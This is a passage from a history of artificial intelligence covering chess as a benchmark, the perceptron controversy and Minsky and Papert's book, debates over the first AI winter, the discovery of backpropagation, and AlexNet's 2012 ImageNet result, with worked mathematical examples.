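Administration was only one of several sources. Newell told Feigenbaum that the strongest influence on his early career was a talk at RAND by Oliver Selfridge of MIT, about a program that could tell an X from an O. Selfridge's program dealt with perception, which the Logic Theorist left out.

### Chess as the standard test

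Chess, the problem the group had set aside in 1955, soon became the task by which the public and many researchers judged machine intelligence. Ensmenger (2011) traces how this happened in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* The title comes from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify using expensive computer time for chess in 1965 and did so by comparing the game to the fruit fly that geneticists breed in laboratories. Simon put the comparison into print in 1973.

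Claude Shannon had already made the case for chess in 1950. Its moves and goal are sharply defined, and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He argued that since people generally think chess requires thought, a successful program would force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Simon went further and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger's article cites this line to 1973, but *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (Ensmenger, 2011), the slides for a talk, dates it to 1958. If the earlier date is right, Simon was expressing a hope for research that had hardly begun.

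No computer can search every line of play in chess, because about 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns give well over 10^130 of them. Shannon saw two ways to reduce the search. A program can examine every possible move but look only a few turns ahead, or it can use judgement to follow a few promising lines much further. He preferred the selective approach because people seem to play that way, but worked out only the brute-force one in detail.

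That method is called minimax. The program builds a tree of moves and replies to a fixed depth and scores each final position, partly by adding up the values of the remaining pieces. It then works backward through the tree, assuming that one player always picks the branch with the highest score and the opponent always picks the lowest. Apart from the scoring, the procedure needs almost no knowledge of chess, and it plays better on a faster computer.

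In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon insisted that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, as a deliberate simulation of human thought. But a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, and programmers almost completely abandoned their selective approach. Meanwhile, research suggested that human players seldom look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked that he used to think chess required thought. McCarthy complained that it was as if geneticists had spent their time racing fruit flies, which would mainly have produced "very fast fruit flies".

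Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess drew researchers away from more general ideas. His evidence is good, but the Christmas story and the theory behind it explain only part of what happened. Simon's theory gave researchers a reason to take up chess, but they then succeeded with minimax by ignoring the theory. They stayed with chess because their programs improved visibly every year, at a time when most of AI had little progress to show. Visible progress mattered a great deal in the 1970s, after the critical Lighthill Report in Britain had helped to reduce funding.

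### Simon's forecasts

In a 1958 paper, Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, and the machine that won used a method they had not considered a route to understanding thought, so its victory did not matter for the reason they had expected.

The same paper, as quoted in *The Logic Theorist and its children*, says that there are already machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they will handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. That forecast can't be tested because it has no date. In the 1960s Simon gave one, wrongly predicting that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

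Both forecasts that gave dates are reasonable if other intelligent tasks differ from proving theorems mainly in the size of the search. If a program could handle logic in 1956, programs should be able to handle chess within a few years and office work some time later. Simon drew this expectation from the program itself, which he had helped to build, so a founding narrative cannot explain how he came to it. But he kept it through the 1960s, when chess programs were still so weak that a ten-year-old beat one.

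### Whose skills count as intelligence

Many critics suspect that the founders mistook what they were good at for intelligence itself. The Computer History Museum, in a text on games in AI, calls the pioneers' view "masculine-gendered" and Eurocentric because it places logic, mathematics and problem solving above bodily, emotional, social and cultural abilities. In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam made a feminist case against AI's picture of the knower. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman considers AI a good way to expose what its builders assume about people, since they have to choose which human behaviour to reproduce. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Ensmenger cites, objected to games of any kind. He wanted researchers to turn from manipulating symbols to building machines that interact with their physical surroundings.

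Some evidence supports the suspicion. Shannon and Turing were keen amateur chess players. In the 1950s and 1960s, computer companies looked for chess players when they hired programmers, and Ensmenger finds that people in the industry assumed that skill at chess meant general intelligence. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day as part of a broad attack on AI, researchers arranged for him to play one. He lost, and they publicised the result as if it answered his criticism. Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and his argument did not depend on his skill.

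The usual reply is that chess and logic were tractable and easy to measure. In a talk given when the Logic Theorist was a few months old, Newell and Simon conceded that such tasks might look frivolous, but asked their audience to see them as a way to gain basic knowledge for later applications. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's points out that every tournament chess player has a numerical rating, which researchers can also use to measure a machine's progress. Newell, Simon and Shaw's switch from geometry to logic in 1955 strongly supports this reply, because they made it to avoid a technical difficulty. Simon is also an awkward example for the critics, because he was a political scientist whose expertise was in how organisations work.

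Tractability explains the choice of chess less well. Checkers, Nim and Go also have clear rules and winners, as Ensmenger notes, and an early focus on Go might have taken the field in a very different direction. Chess had ratings, tournaments and a large literature in a notation that programmers could easily use, and some of these advantages make performance at a game easier to measure. But chess also had prestige in the West, which doesn't make performance easier to measure.

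The criticism is strongest against what the founders concluded from their choices. Newell and Simon left vision out of the Logic Theorist because it was hard to program, which was a sensible way to begin. When Simon wrote that a chess machine would reach the core of human intellectual endeavour, he in effect left vision out again, this time because he did not count it as part of that core. The programs had done nothing in the meantime to support that judgement.

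### Feigenbaum's rival view

Feigenbaum came to disagree with his teacher on a different point, arguing in 1977 that a program's power to solve problems comes primarily from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. At Stanford he promoted what he called knowledge engineering, in which researchers build an expert system by interviewing specialists such as physicians and watching them work.

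The Logic Theorist's record gives Feigenbaum's view some support. Its methods of inference were few and simple, and it could always draw on the preceding theorems of *Principia*. But Feigenbaum kept much of Simon's conception, since an expert system still works on a defined problem, such as diagnosing a disease.

His case also suggests that a founding story can inspire people without fixing their views of intelligence. He heard the announcement in person, it changed the course of his life, and he was still retelling it half a century later. Yet he gave up the idea that general search methods are the main source of intelligence, because two decades of experience with programs had suggested otherwise.

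Feigenbaum told Knuth another story that raises doubts about explicit rules. Before visiting the Soviet Union in the 1960s, he hired a graduate student to teach him Russian. The student taught him grammar, because that was what the student knew, and Feigenbaum arrived able to "say nothing perfectly". He recommended the lesson to AI researchers.

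## The perceptron and the story of its suppression

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced in Washington that it was funding a machine that would learn from examples instead of following explicit rules. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, called it the perceptron. In the familiar story, Rosenblatt had the right idea too early, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such machines could not do even simple tasks. Funders and researchers, the story continues, then abandoned neural networks until a few loyal researchers revived them in the 1980s. *The Perceptron*, an article in the Indian Institute of Science magazine *IISc Connect*, names "an age-old tale of scientific rivalry" as a key reason for the delay.

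### How a perceptron learns

At the Washington announcement, Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. In 100 trials with squares placed at random on the left or right of a field, the simulation identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence.

Rosenblatt's team at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory also built the machine, the Mark I. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the perceptron's history, uses the operator's manual to describe it. A 20-by-20 grid of photocells registered a projected shape and sent signals through deliberately disordered wiring to 512 association units. These sent signals to eight response units, each with a lamp that showed its answer. Only the connections between the association and response units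 could change, and small motors turned the dials that set their strengths.

Each response unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. With two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *θ*, it fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*. In a simple version of the learning rule, the weights and threshold change only when the unit's output is wrong. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by one. If the unit fires when it shouldn't, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by one.

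Suppose a unit has to learn to fire when at least one of two inputs is on (1 rather than 0), and both weights and the threshold *θ* start at 0. When only the first input is on, the unit wrongly stays silent, so *w*₁ becomes 1 and *θ* becomes −1. When both inputs are off, it now wrongly fires, so *θ* returns to 0. The same two errors occur when only the second input is on and then both are off again. After those corrections, both weights are 1, the threshold is 0 and every answer is right.

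Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights and threshold gives the right answers, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky said in an interview quoted by Olazaran that he did not believe this at first. The claim turned out to be correct, and Minsky began to worry about what such a machine could not do.

According to Olazaran, the perceptron in the 1958 demonstration classified two shapes as alike if they covered the same part of its field, regardless of their geometry. It could tell left from right, but it would have failed to distinguish triangles from squares if they were about the same size and placed at random.

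### What one unit cannot compute

The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or, the task of firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit that receives the two inputs directly would have to satisfy four inequalities:

1. With both inputs off it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
2. With only the first on it must fire, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
3. With only the second on it must fire, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
4. With both on it must stay silent, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

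Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the fourth inequality. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so training cannot succeed.

Three units can compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The first unit fires if at least one input is on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 0.5), and the second fires only if both are on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 1.5). The third takes the outputs of the first two and fires only if the first is on and the second is off (weights 1 and −1, threshold 0.5). The Mark I's association units were wired randomly, so they could have included the first two units by chance. More generally, a single unit can compute "not both", and enough of these units connected together can compute any logical function. The proof therefore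 sets no limit on what networks with several layers can compute.

In 1969, researchers lacked an efficient way to train such networks. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct answer, but nobody knows the correct answer for a unit in the middle of a network. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nils Nilsson, who worked on the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), gives this as the main reason neural networks fell out of favour.

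Minsky and Papert's book covered much more than exclusive-or. They studied perceptrons that compute many features of a picture, each from a limited number of points, and then weigh the features together. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of online course notes, lists what they proved beside what readers wrongly concluded. A perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one feature depends on every point. No perceptron with features of limited size can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. These theorems correctly describe how the resources needed for a task grow with the size of the picture, but they do not show that neural networks are useless for vision.

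But the book encouraged the broader reading. Near the end, Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected extending perceptrons to several layers to be sterile, though they called this an intuitive judgement and left the question open to research.

### How the winners told it

In the autumn of 1989 Olazaran went to the United States to interview participants in the controversy, and gathered that it had at times been bitter. Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and people remembered their quarrels at conferences as a great spectator sport. Charles Rosen, who worked on neural networks at SRI, mentioned speculation that Minsky resented seeing "an upstart" become famous in a field he had abandoned for lack of success. Marshall Yovits, who had managed the Navy's funding, complained that people at MIT accused Rosenblatt of chasing publicity. He thought a government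 office had to publicise the work it funded. Both Rosen and Yovits had backed neural networks, so their memories are hardly neutral.

Olazaran disputes the claim, often made in short histories, that Rosenblatt brought the reaction on himself by exaggerating. He points out that Rosenblatt acknowledged his machine's limits and complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Rosenblatt also wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas", so the reporters did not invent all of it. Olazaran's comparison with symbolic AI is more persuasive. In 1970 *Life* magazine published a wildly exaggerated article about Shakey, which infuriated the researchers. Rosen nevertheless recalled that it had brought them "a lot of notoriety", and Olazaran thinks it helped them get funding. If both camps received inflated coverage and only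 the perceptron camp collapsed, such coverage cannot fully explain the collapse.

In a later article, which Triple Ampersand summarises, Olazaran used a distinction from the sociologist Trevor Pinch. People outside a research area tend to treat an old dispute as settled and use it to explain the past, which Pinch calls the official-history mode. For those who work in the area, parts of the dispute remain open. Everyone agreed that Minsky and Papert had shown the limits of single-layer perceptrons. According to the official history, they had also shown that several layers would not help, and their book had ended the funding. Researchers in the area knew that the book contained no such proof, and they thought it played a smaller part in the loss of funding.

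Olazaran argues that the winners of the perceptron controversy, the symbolic AI researchers, wrote its official history. They believed that neural networks were diverting money from their own projects, and they promoted a version in which neural networks had been refuted. After the revival of neural networks in the 1980s, connectionists rewrote this history. They still treated Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as the turning point, but now blamed it for what they saw as the undeserved neglect of their field.

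Of the stories so far, the winners' version is the most likely to have changed what researchers believed. People accepted through the 1970s that extra layers could not overcome the perceptron's limits, although anyone could have checked the three-unit solution in a few minutes. But they also had no good way to train several layers, which was reason enough to work on something else. The false story and the training problem both discouraged work on perceptrons, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

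The dates also weaken the case against the book. Nilsson places the decline in the 1960s, and the SRI group had moved from its neural network project to Shakey within that decade. The decline began before the book was published, although Minsky and Papert had started their study in the early 1960s and their results may have had some influence before publication.

In *Neural networks, 1900 – 1990*, a lecture at Berkeley, Liu (2024) keeps the familiar sequence of a perceptron era, a winter in the 1960s and 1970s, and a spring in the 1980s, but gives a technical explanation for it. Liu argues that connectionism died because researchers could not scale up their networks, and came back when a new training method let them do so. On this reading, Minsky and Papert's deeper objection was that networks which handle small problems would need impractical amounts of computation for large ones. This fits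 the theorems better than the exclusive-or story does, and it matches Nilsson's recollection. It explains less well why so few people looked for a training method in the meantime, and Olazaran's account of reputations and funding is still needed to explain that.

### The huntsman's version

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, parodied the rewritten history as the story of Snow White. The science of cybernetics has two daughters, a natural one who builds models of the mind from simplified neurons and an artificial one who builds them from programs. When Lord DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, arrives with the largest coffers in the kingdom, the artificial sister grows jealous and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her rival. They return with a heart, but it is a pig's. The heart stands for their proofs about networks with one layer, which readers took to mean that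 the whole approach had failed.

Papert admitted "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were a waste of money and effort. But he said that more than half of their book describes surprising things that perceptrons can do. He and Minsky had wanted to find out which tasks suited which machines. For example, a small perceptron of the kind they studied can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether an object is in one piece.

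Papert blamed the book's reception on a habit of AI researchers in both camps, who looked for a single mechanism behind all intelligence and therefore treated any limit as a judgment on the whole mechanism. He compared this to explaining a tiger's stripes by the origin of life. He traced the habit partly to "the mythic nature of AI's original enterprise of mind building mind", and partly to the mathematicians who created the field and to sponsors who wanted broad promises. This is a participant's testimony that a founding ambition affected how researchers read evidence. It also suits Papert, because it shifts the blame from the book to its readers, even though he and Minsky made the remark about sterile extensions themselves.

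In the essay, Papert thought that culture explained the renewed excitement about connectionism better than the usual account, which credited more powerful computers and new ways to train networks. He did not believe that account because the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". One of them, a network that learned exclusive-or, needed 2,232 repetitions to learn four cases, which a believer could take as proof that connectionism worked and a sceptic as proof that it barely did. Papert pointed instead to cultural changes. The public had heard of supercomputers, biology had become the most exciting science, and people were turning from strict rationalism towards holistic ways of thinking. He borrowed Sherry Turkle's term "sustaining myth" for ideas that strengthened connectionism without contributing to it technically. He thought that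 the fairy-tale shape of its history had added at least a little to its appeal.

Papert's argument about small computers is good, but it shows only that hardware was not the obstacle. A demonstration that could have run in 1970 still required someone to know the training method and think it worth trying. Papert offered no evidence that anyone joined the field because of the story, and the connectionists who had kept working when the field had little support obviously believed in networks before the revival. He also warned that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because nobody had shown that small networks would keep working at realistic sizes. His warning fairly described the evidence in 1988 but has failed badly as a forecast.

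The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* passed the parody on to readers as a "capsule history of computer science". In *Seymour Papert Presentation, NECC June 1991*, a talk at a conference on computers in education, Papert (1991) said that people in some circles saw him as "a kind of villain".

### Two ideas of intelligence and one set of patrons

In *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart (1991) trace the quarrel back to the early 1950s and describe two opposed visions of what computers could be. Smith (1997), in *The Connectionist Mind*, writes that the symbols in symbolic AI are roughly the terms and concepts that people notice when they reflect on their own reasoning.

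Rosenblatt started from the question of how memory works. Some neurophysiologists of the 1950s thought that the brain stores coded images and matches new sensations against them. Rosenblatt sided with those who thought that experience strengthens some pathways over others, so that a memory exists only as a readiness to respond in a certain way. If he was right, a particular fact or rule need not have a specific location in a brain or in a machine modelled on it. On this view, learning is the core of intelligence. The Logic Theorist, by contrast, used axioms and rules that its programmers had given it to search for a proof.

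Penn thinks the two sides had more in common than this contrast suggests. His doctoral thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, compares Simon, Rosenblatt, McCarthy and Minsky, all of whom adapted existing ideas. Rosenblatt drew on Hayek's economics and on a kind of statistics concerned with useful results. Penn argues that all four also depended on the Cold War mobilisation of science and that their work helped make the mathematical control of social behaviour seem normal. The two sides did share a patron, the Office of Naval Research, which supported both Rosenblatt and some of Minsky's early work.

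Other writers give Hayek a larger role. Pasquinelli (2021), in *How to Make a Class*, credits him with the first systematic treatise on connectionism, *The Sensory Order* (1952). *The Future will not be Calculated*, an article on neural networks and neoliberal thought, adds the psychologist Donald Hebb and argues that Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt all believed networks could learn and adapt in ways that no single neuron or person could, without a government to direct them. Their ideas are similar, but *The Sensory Order* is a book about perception, and Rosenblatt could use it without sharing Hayek's opinion of markets. Shared patrons also cannot explain why Simon thought of intelligence as search and Rosenblatt as learning.

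### Whether there was a first AI winter

Popular histories often merge the decline of neural networks with a supposed collapse of AI as a whole. Triple Ampersand, for instance, mentions "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research" after the 1969 book. In the more common version, the first AI winter lasted from 1974 to 1980 and began with the Lighthill Report of 1973, after which governments on both sides of the Atlantic lost patience.

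In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, another column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh tests this against membership figures. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. The group had 1,241 members when the Lighthill Report appeared, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its deepest, it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, which many histories treat as a golden age.

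Some laboratories did suffer. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the Lighthill Report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. In the same year, the US Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had received large contracts with little formality and now had to justify their work. Haigh points out that people from these places gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field.

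Joining an interest group costs little, and its membership can rise while budgets fall. Haigh presents his membership figures as a first step, and they cannot show how many people had paid research posts, but they do rule out a general loss of interest. We can learn almost nothing from them about neural networks, which were a small part of AI by then and could have had their own winter while symbolic AI grew. Haigh's figures are therefore compatible with Olazaran's account of the researchers who lost out.

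Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts, traces the term "AI winter" to a panel discussion in 1984, when companies were rushing to buy expert systems. Senior researchers feared that expectations had risen too high, and the moderator, Drew McDermott, urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter". Funding collapsed a few years later, and writers then applied the term to the 1970s as well, though nobody had called that period a winter at the time.

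### The winter as an argument

People who see AI's past as a cycle of booms and winters have a simple reason to discount new forecasts. Researchers have repeatedly promised thinking machines and been wrong, so the current promises are probably wrong too. The same reasoning counts against warnings, because a danger from highly capable machines seems less pressing if such machines never arrive. Muehlhauser kept meeting this argument while studying possible risks from advanced AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and he checked it against the original forecasts.

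He found one clear period of excessive optimism about machines with human-level intelligence, from 1956 to about 1973. Simon made his predictions in this period, as did the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosive advance in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. But the optimism was less widespread than its most quoted examples suggest. Minsky denied making the forecast of human-level intelligence within three to eight years that *Life* attributed to him. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years.

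In the boom of the early 1980s, by contrast, companies and journalists were excited about expert systems that did narrow, profitable jobs, so the failure of those products to meet expectations is weak evidence about forecasts of general intelligence. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. He warns that the collection is unrepresentative, since about 70 per cent of its 65 forecasts come from three groups of people, so the small number should not carry much weight alone. Still, histories of the period agree that most researchers had become cautious by the mid-1970s.

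The record therefore contains only one large failure by some of the field's founders. That failure is a reason to distrust researchers who predict from a new method's first success that it will do everything people can do, but a poor reason to dismiss forecasts made decades later by other people on other evidence. Enthusiasts have also concluded from the revival of neural networks that confident sceptics delay good ideas, which is an equally poor generalisation from one case.

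Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He had no long list of failed predictions to cite, so he argued from what the programs of the time did and how they differed from human thinking. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument from a philosopher with Dreyfus's background, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He was less sure that he would have seen this in 1965, when most experts thought Dreyfus was wrong.

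## Backpropagation, AlexNet and intelligence as learning from examples

The researchers who kept working on neural networks while most of the AI field ignored them acquired a founding narrative of their own. In it, a few believers led by Geoffrey Hinton hold on for decades while colleagues mock them, until an image-recognition contest in 2012 proves them right. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, wrote a book about them, *Genius Makers*. Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, a digest of a podcast interview with Metz, includes the most dramatic scene, a secret auction in which technology companies bid for Hinton and the two students who had won the contest with him. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he preferred to work with Google.

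Journalists call Hinton the "godfather of AI", and his university used the label in a headline, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. They often extend it to Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on neural networks when the field had little support. Hinton championed backpropagation, the method that trains almost all of today's neural networks, but he did not invent it.

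### How backpropagation works

Rosenblatt could not work out how to correct the units in the middle of a network. Backpropagation solves this problem by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error in the network's output.

In a chain with only two weights, *w*₁ multiplies the input *x* to give *h*, and *w*₂ multiplies *h* to give the output *y*. If *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3, then *h* = 2 and *y* = 6. The correct answer is 5, and the aim is to reduce ½(*y* − 5)², a standard measure of error.

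1. The output is too high by 6 − 5 = 1.
2. Raising *w*₂ slightly raises the output by *h* = 2 times as much, so the gradient for *w*₂ (the rate at which the measure of error grows with it) is 1 × 2 = 2.
3. The error now travels back through *w*₂ to the middle of the chain, where it becomes 1 × 3 = 3.
4. Raising *w*₁ slightly raises *h* by *x* = 1 times as much, so the gradient for *w*₁ is 3 × 1 = 3.
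5. Each weight moves a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.05, *w*₂ becomes 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 and *w*₁ becomes 2 − 0.15 = 1.85.

The new output is 1.85 × 2.9 = 5.365, which is too high by 0.365 instead of 1. Further repetitions bring the output closer to 5.

The name comes from the backward step through *w*₂, which gives the middle of the chain an error signal even though nobody has specified what *h* should be. In a larger network, each unit adds up the error signals from all the units it feeds. A single backward pass yields the gradient for every weight, and Olazaran notes that it takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again to measure the change in error, and repeat this for each weight, which takes a million runs for a million weights. Minsky once built a learning machine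 that worked roughly this way but never published it.

Real networks also pass each sum through a curve. Without one, a single weight (here, 6) could replace the whole chain of multiplications. Backpropagation then also multiplies the signal travelling back by the slope of the curve. Rosenblatt's units used a step, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope there is zero and no signal gets through. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams used a smooth S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, its slope at an output *o* is *o*(1 − *o*). This is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and only about 0.01 at 0.99, so units with outputs near 0.5 change the most.

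Replacing a step with a curve looks like a small change, and Papert told Olazaran that everybody in the 1960s already knew about this kind of gradual improvement. But Bernard Widrow, who trained single units by following the gradient at Stanford around 1960, spent years failing to train two layers, and later said his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Liu quotes him in *Backstory of Backpropagation* and is puzzled that none of the pioneers found it. Liu's best guess is bad luck, and the next is that everyone "knew" real nerve cells either fire or do not, so artificial ones had to do the same.

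### Who discovered it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs an AI laboratory in Switzerland, has spent years documenting earlier versions of backpropagation. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he traced its ingredients to control theory, the mathematics of steering rockets and other machines. The chronology below draws on work by Schmidhuber, Olazaran and Liu.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
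| Early 1960s | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and others | Derived the backward calculation for problems in control theory |
| 1967 | Shun'ichi Amari | Proposed training networks with several layers by following the gradient; his student Saito ran it on a computer |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Gave the general, efficient form, with computer code, in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Used the method for political forecasting in a Harvard thesis; published its application to neural networks in 1982 |
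| 1985 | Yann LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States | Separately published similar methods for neural networks |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Published the version that researchers took up, with examples of what the hidden units learned |

Werbos came closest to changing this history. Around 1971 his thesis committee at Harvard told him to find a reputable backer, so he took backpropagation to Minsky and explained that it got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By Werbos's account, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produces ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. The committee then decided that a simplified version would work but was too slight for a doctorate. Werbos graduated only after the political scientist Karl Deutsch gave him a respectable problem, predicting nationalism from data on social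 communication. Minsky still remembered Werbos's idea when Olazaran interviewed him nearly twenty years after their meeting. He called it trivial and said he had not thought it practical, because it needs so many repetitions and can get stuck.

Hinton helped make backpropagation famous, but he resisted it at first. When Rumelhart worked out the method in 1982, Hinton told him it would fail. He first argued that units that start out alike would stay alike, which researchers can prevent by starting with random weights. He then argued that training would get stuck at a mediocre solution. He spent more than a year on another method, the Boltzmann machine, before returning to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. None of the ten or so students he asked would program it, because real neurons do not send each other exact numbers. He wrote the program himself in a weekend and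 nearly gave up again because the middle units had not developed the pattern he expected, but then he saw that the error was zero.

Hinton did persist with neural networks, as his admirers say, but for several years he rejected the method that eventually made them work. He and his students rejected it partly because it seemed to lack the resemblance to the brain that attracted people to the field.

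Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun reached similar methods within a few years, apparently without knowing of each other, which makes theirs a case of multiple discovery. The earlier versions fit that term less clearly, because they are spread over two decades and several of their inventors were not trying to train a neural network. LeCun wrote in 1988 that control theorists had the algorithm long before, but that its interpretation for neural networks was new.

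Olazaran is reluctant to call Werbos's work in the 1970s a discovery, because he considers a method discovered only once the controversy over its validity has closed, and Werbos could not find the allies to reopen it. This explains well why the idea was not taken up, but it is an odd way to describe what Werbos had done, since his program produced its forecasts regardless of how people at Harvard received it.

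Liu's distinction between priority and paternity is more useful. Linnainmaa came early but influenced almost no one in the field, since other researchers almost never cited his thesis before the 2010s. It was Rumelhart's later work that influenced the whole field. Liu credits Werbos with both priority and paternity, arguing that connectionists picked up the method after his 1982 paper, but the evidence for his influence is thin. Werbos believes the idea spread by word of mouth, and remembers a stranger describing the technique to him at a party near Boston. Rumelhart flatly denied having heard of Werbos before publishing.

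### Schmidhuber's complaint

In 2019 Hinton won the Honda Prize, and the announcement credited him with inventing backpropagation, among other things. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Schmidhuber responded with a 6,300-word critique, in which he listed six false or misleading attributions and complained that Hinton's best-known publications had left out essential earlier work. Hinton answered on Reddit: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that he and his two co-authors had not known the history when they first published. He claimed instead to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this had made it popular. He added that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much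 credit.

Schmidhuber and Hinton agree about more than their tone suggests. Schmidhuber wrote in 2015 that people who popularise a method deserve credit for doing so, and that people who reinvent one must say so once they learn of the earlier work. Hinton's reply meets most of that standard for backpropagation. The remaining complaint is about what Hinton and his colleagues did after they could have known about the earlier work. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber objected that a 2015 review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton cited their own papers on backpropagation and a few others, but not its inventors. That is a reasonable objection to a review article, though Schmidhuber is also a competitor, and the history he wants told includes his own laboratory's work.

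His remedy leaves the breakthrough account largely intact, because he replaces the named individuals with earlier ones and still focuses on who had the idea. During the quarrel, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind suggested crediting ideas instead of individuals.

### The 2012 contest

Neural network researchers had a hard time between about 1995 and 2007. In *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) interviewed three French researchers who took part in the revival of neural networks. One recalled that papers on the subject were practically unpublishable, and that nobody wanted to eat with LeCun when he was a visiting professor at his laboratory. The remaining specialists depended on a single Canadian research institute for support. When the field's main conference refused their papers in 2007, they organised their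 own meeting at a nearby hotel and drove people to it.

Critics of neural networks objected, with good reason, that nobody could guarantee training would find good weights. Training reduces a network's error step by step, and it can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the error further. For a rival method, the support-vector machine, the training problem is convex, which means that any local minimum is also the lowest error possible. A neural network may have many local minima, some of them poor. LeCun replied that if networks did well in tests without a guarantee, the theory was at fault. Results from larger networks and more data supported him.

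The ImageNet contest gave each team about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories to learn from, then tested the teams' programs on new photographs. A program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error if the right one was not among them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

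One of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees described the presentation of the result as if it were already a legend. In his telling, Hinton had locked a young man in a room until the program worked, and the young man, who seemed about 17 and did not understand the questions, floored the great names of computer vision. The young man was Krizhevsky, a graduate student. Speaking six years later, the interviewee gave the error rates as 17 and 27 per cent, which are incorrect, although the margin between them is right.

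In the same anecdote, Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these models were very different from his 1980s models. He said they were exactly the same. This was an exaggeration, since AlexNet used newer techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. But the basic design was old, and two other things had changed far more.

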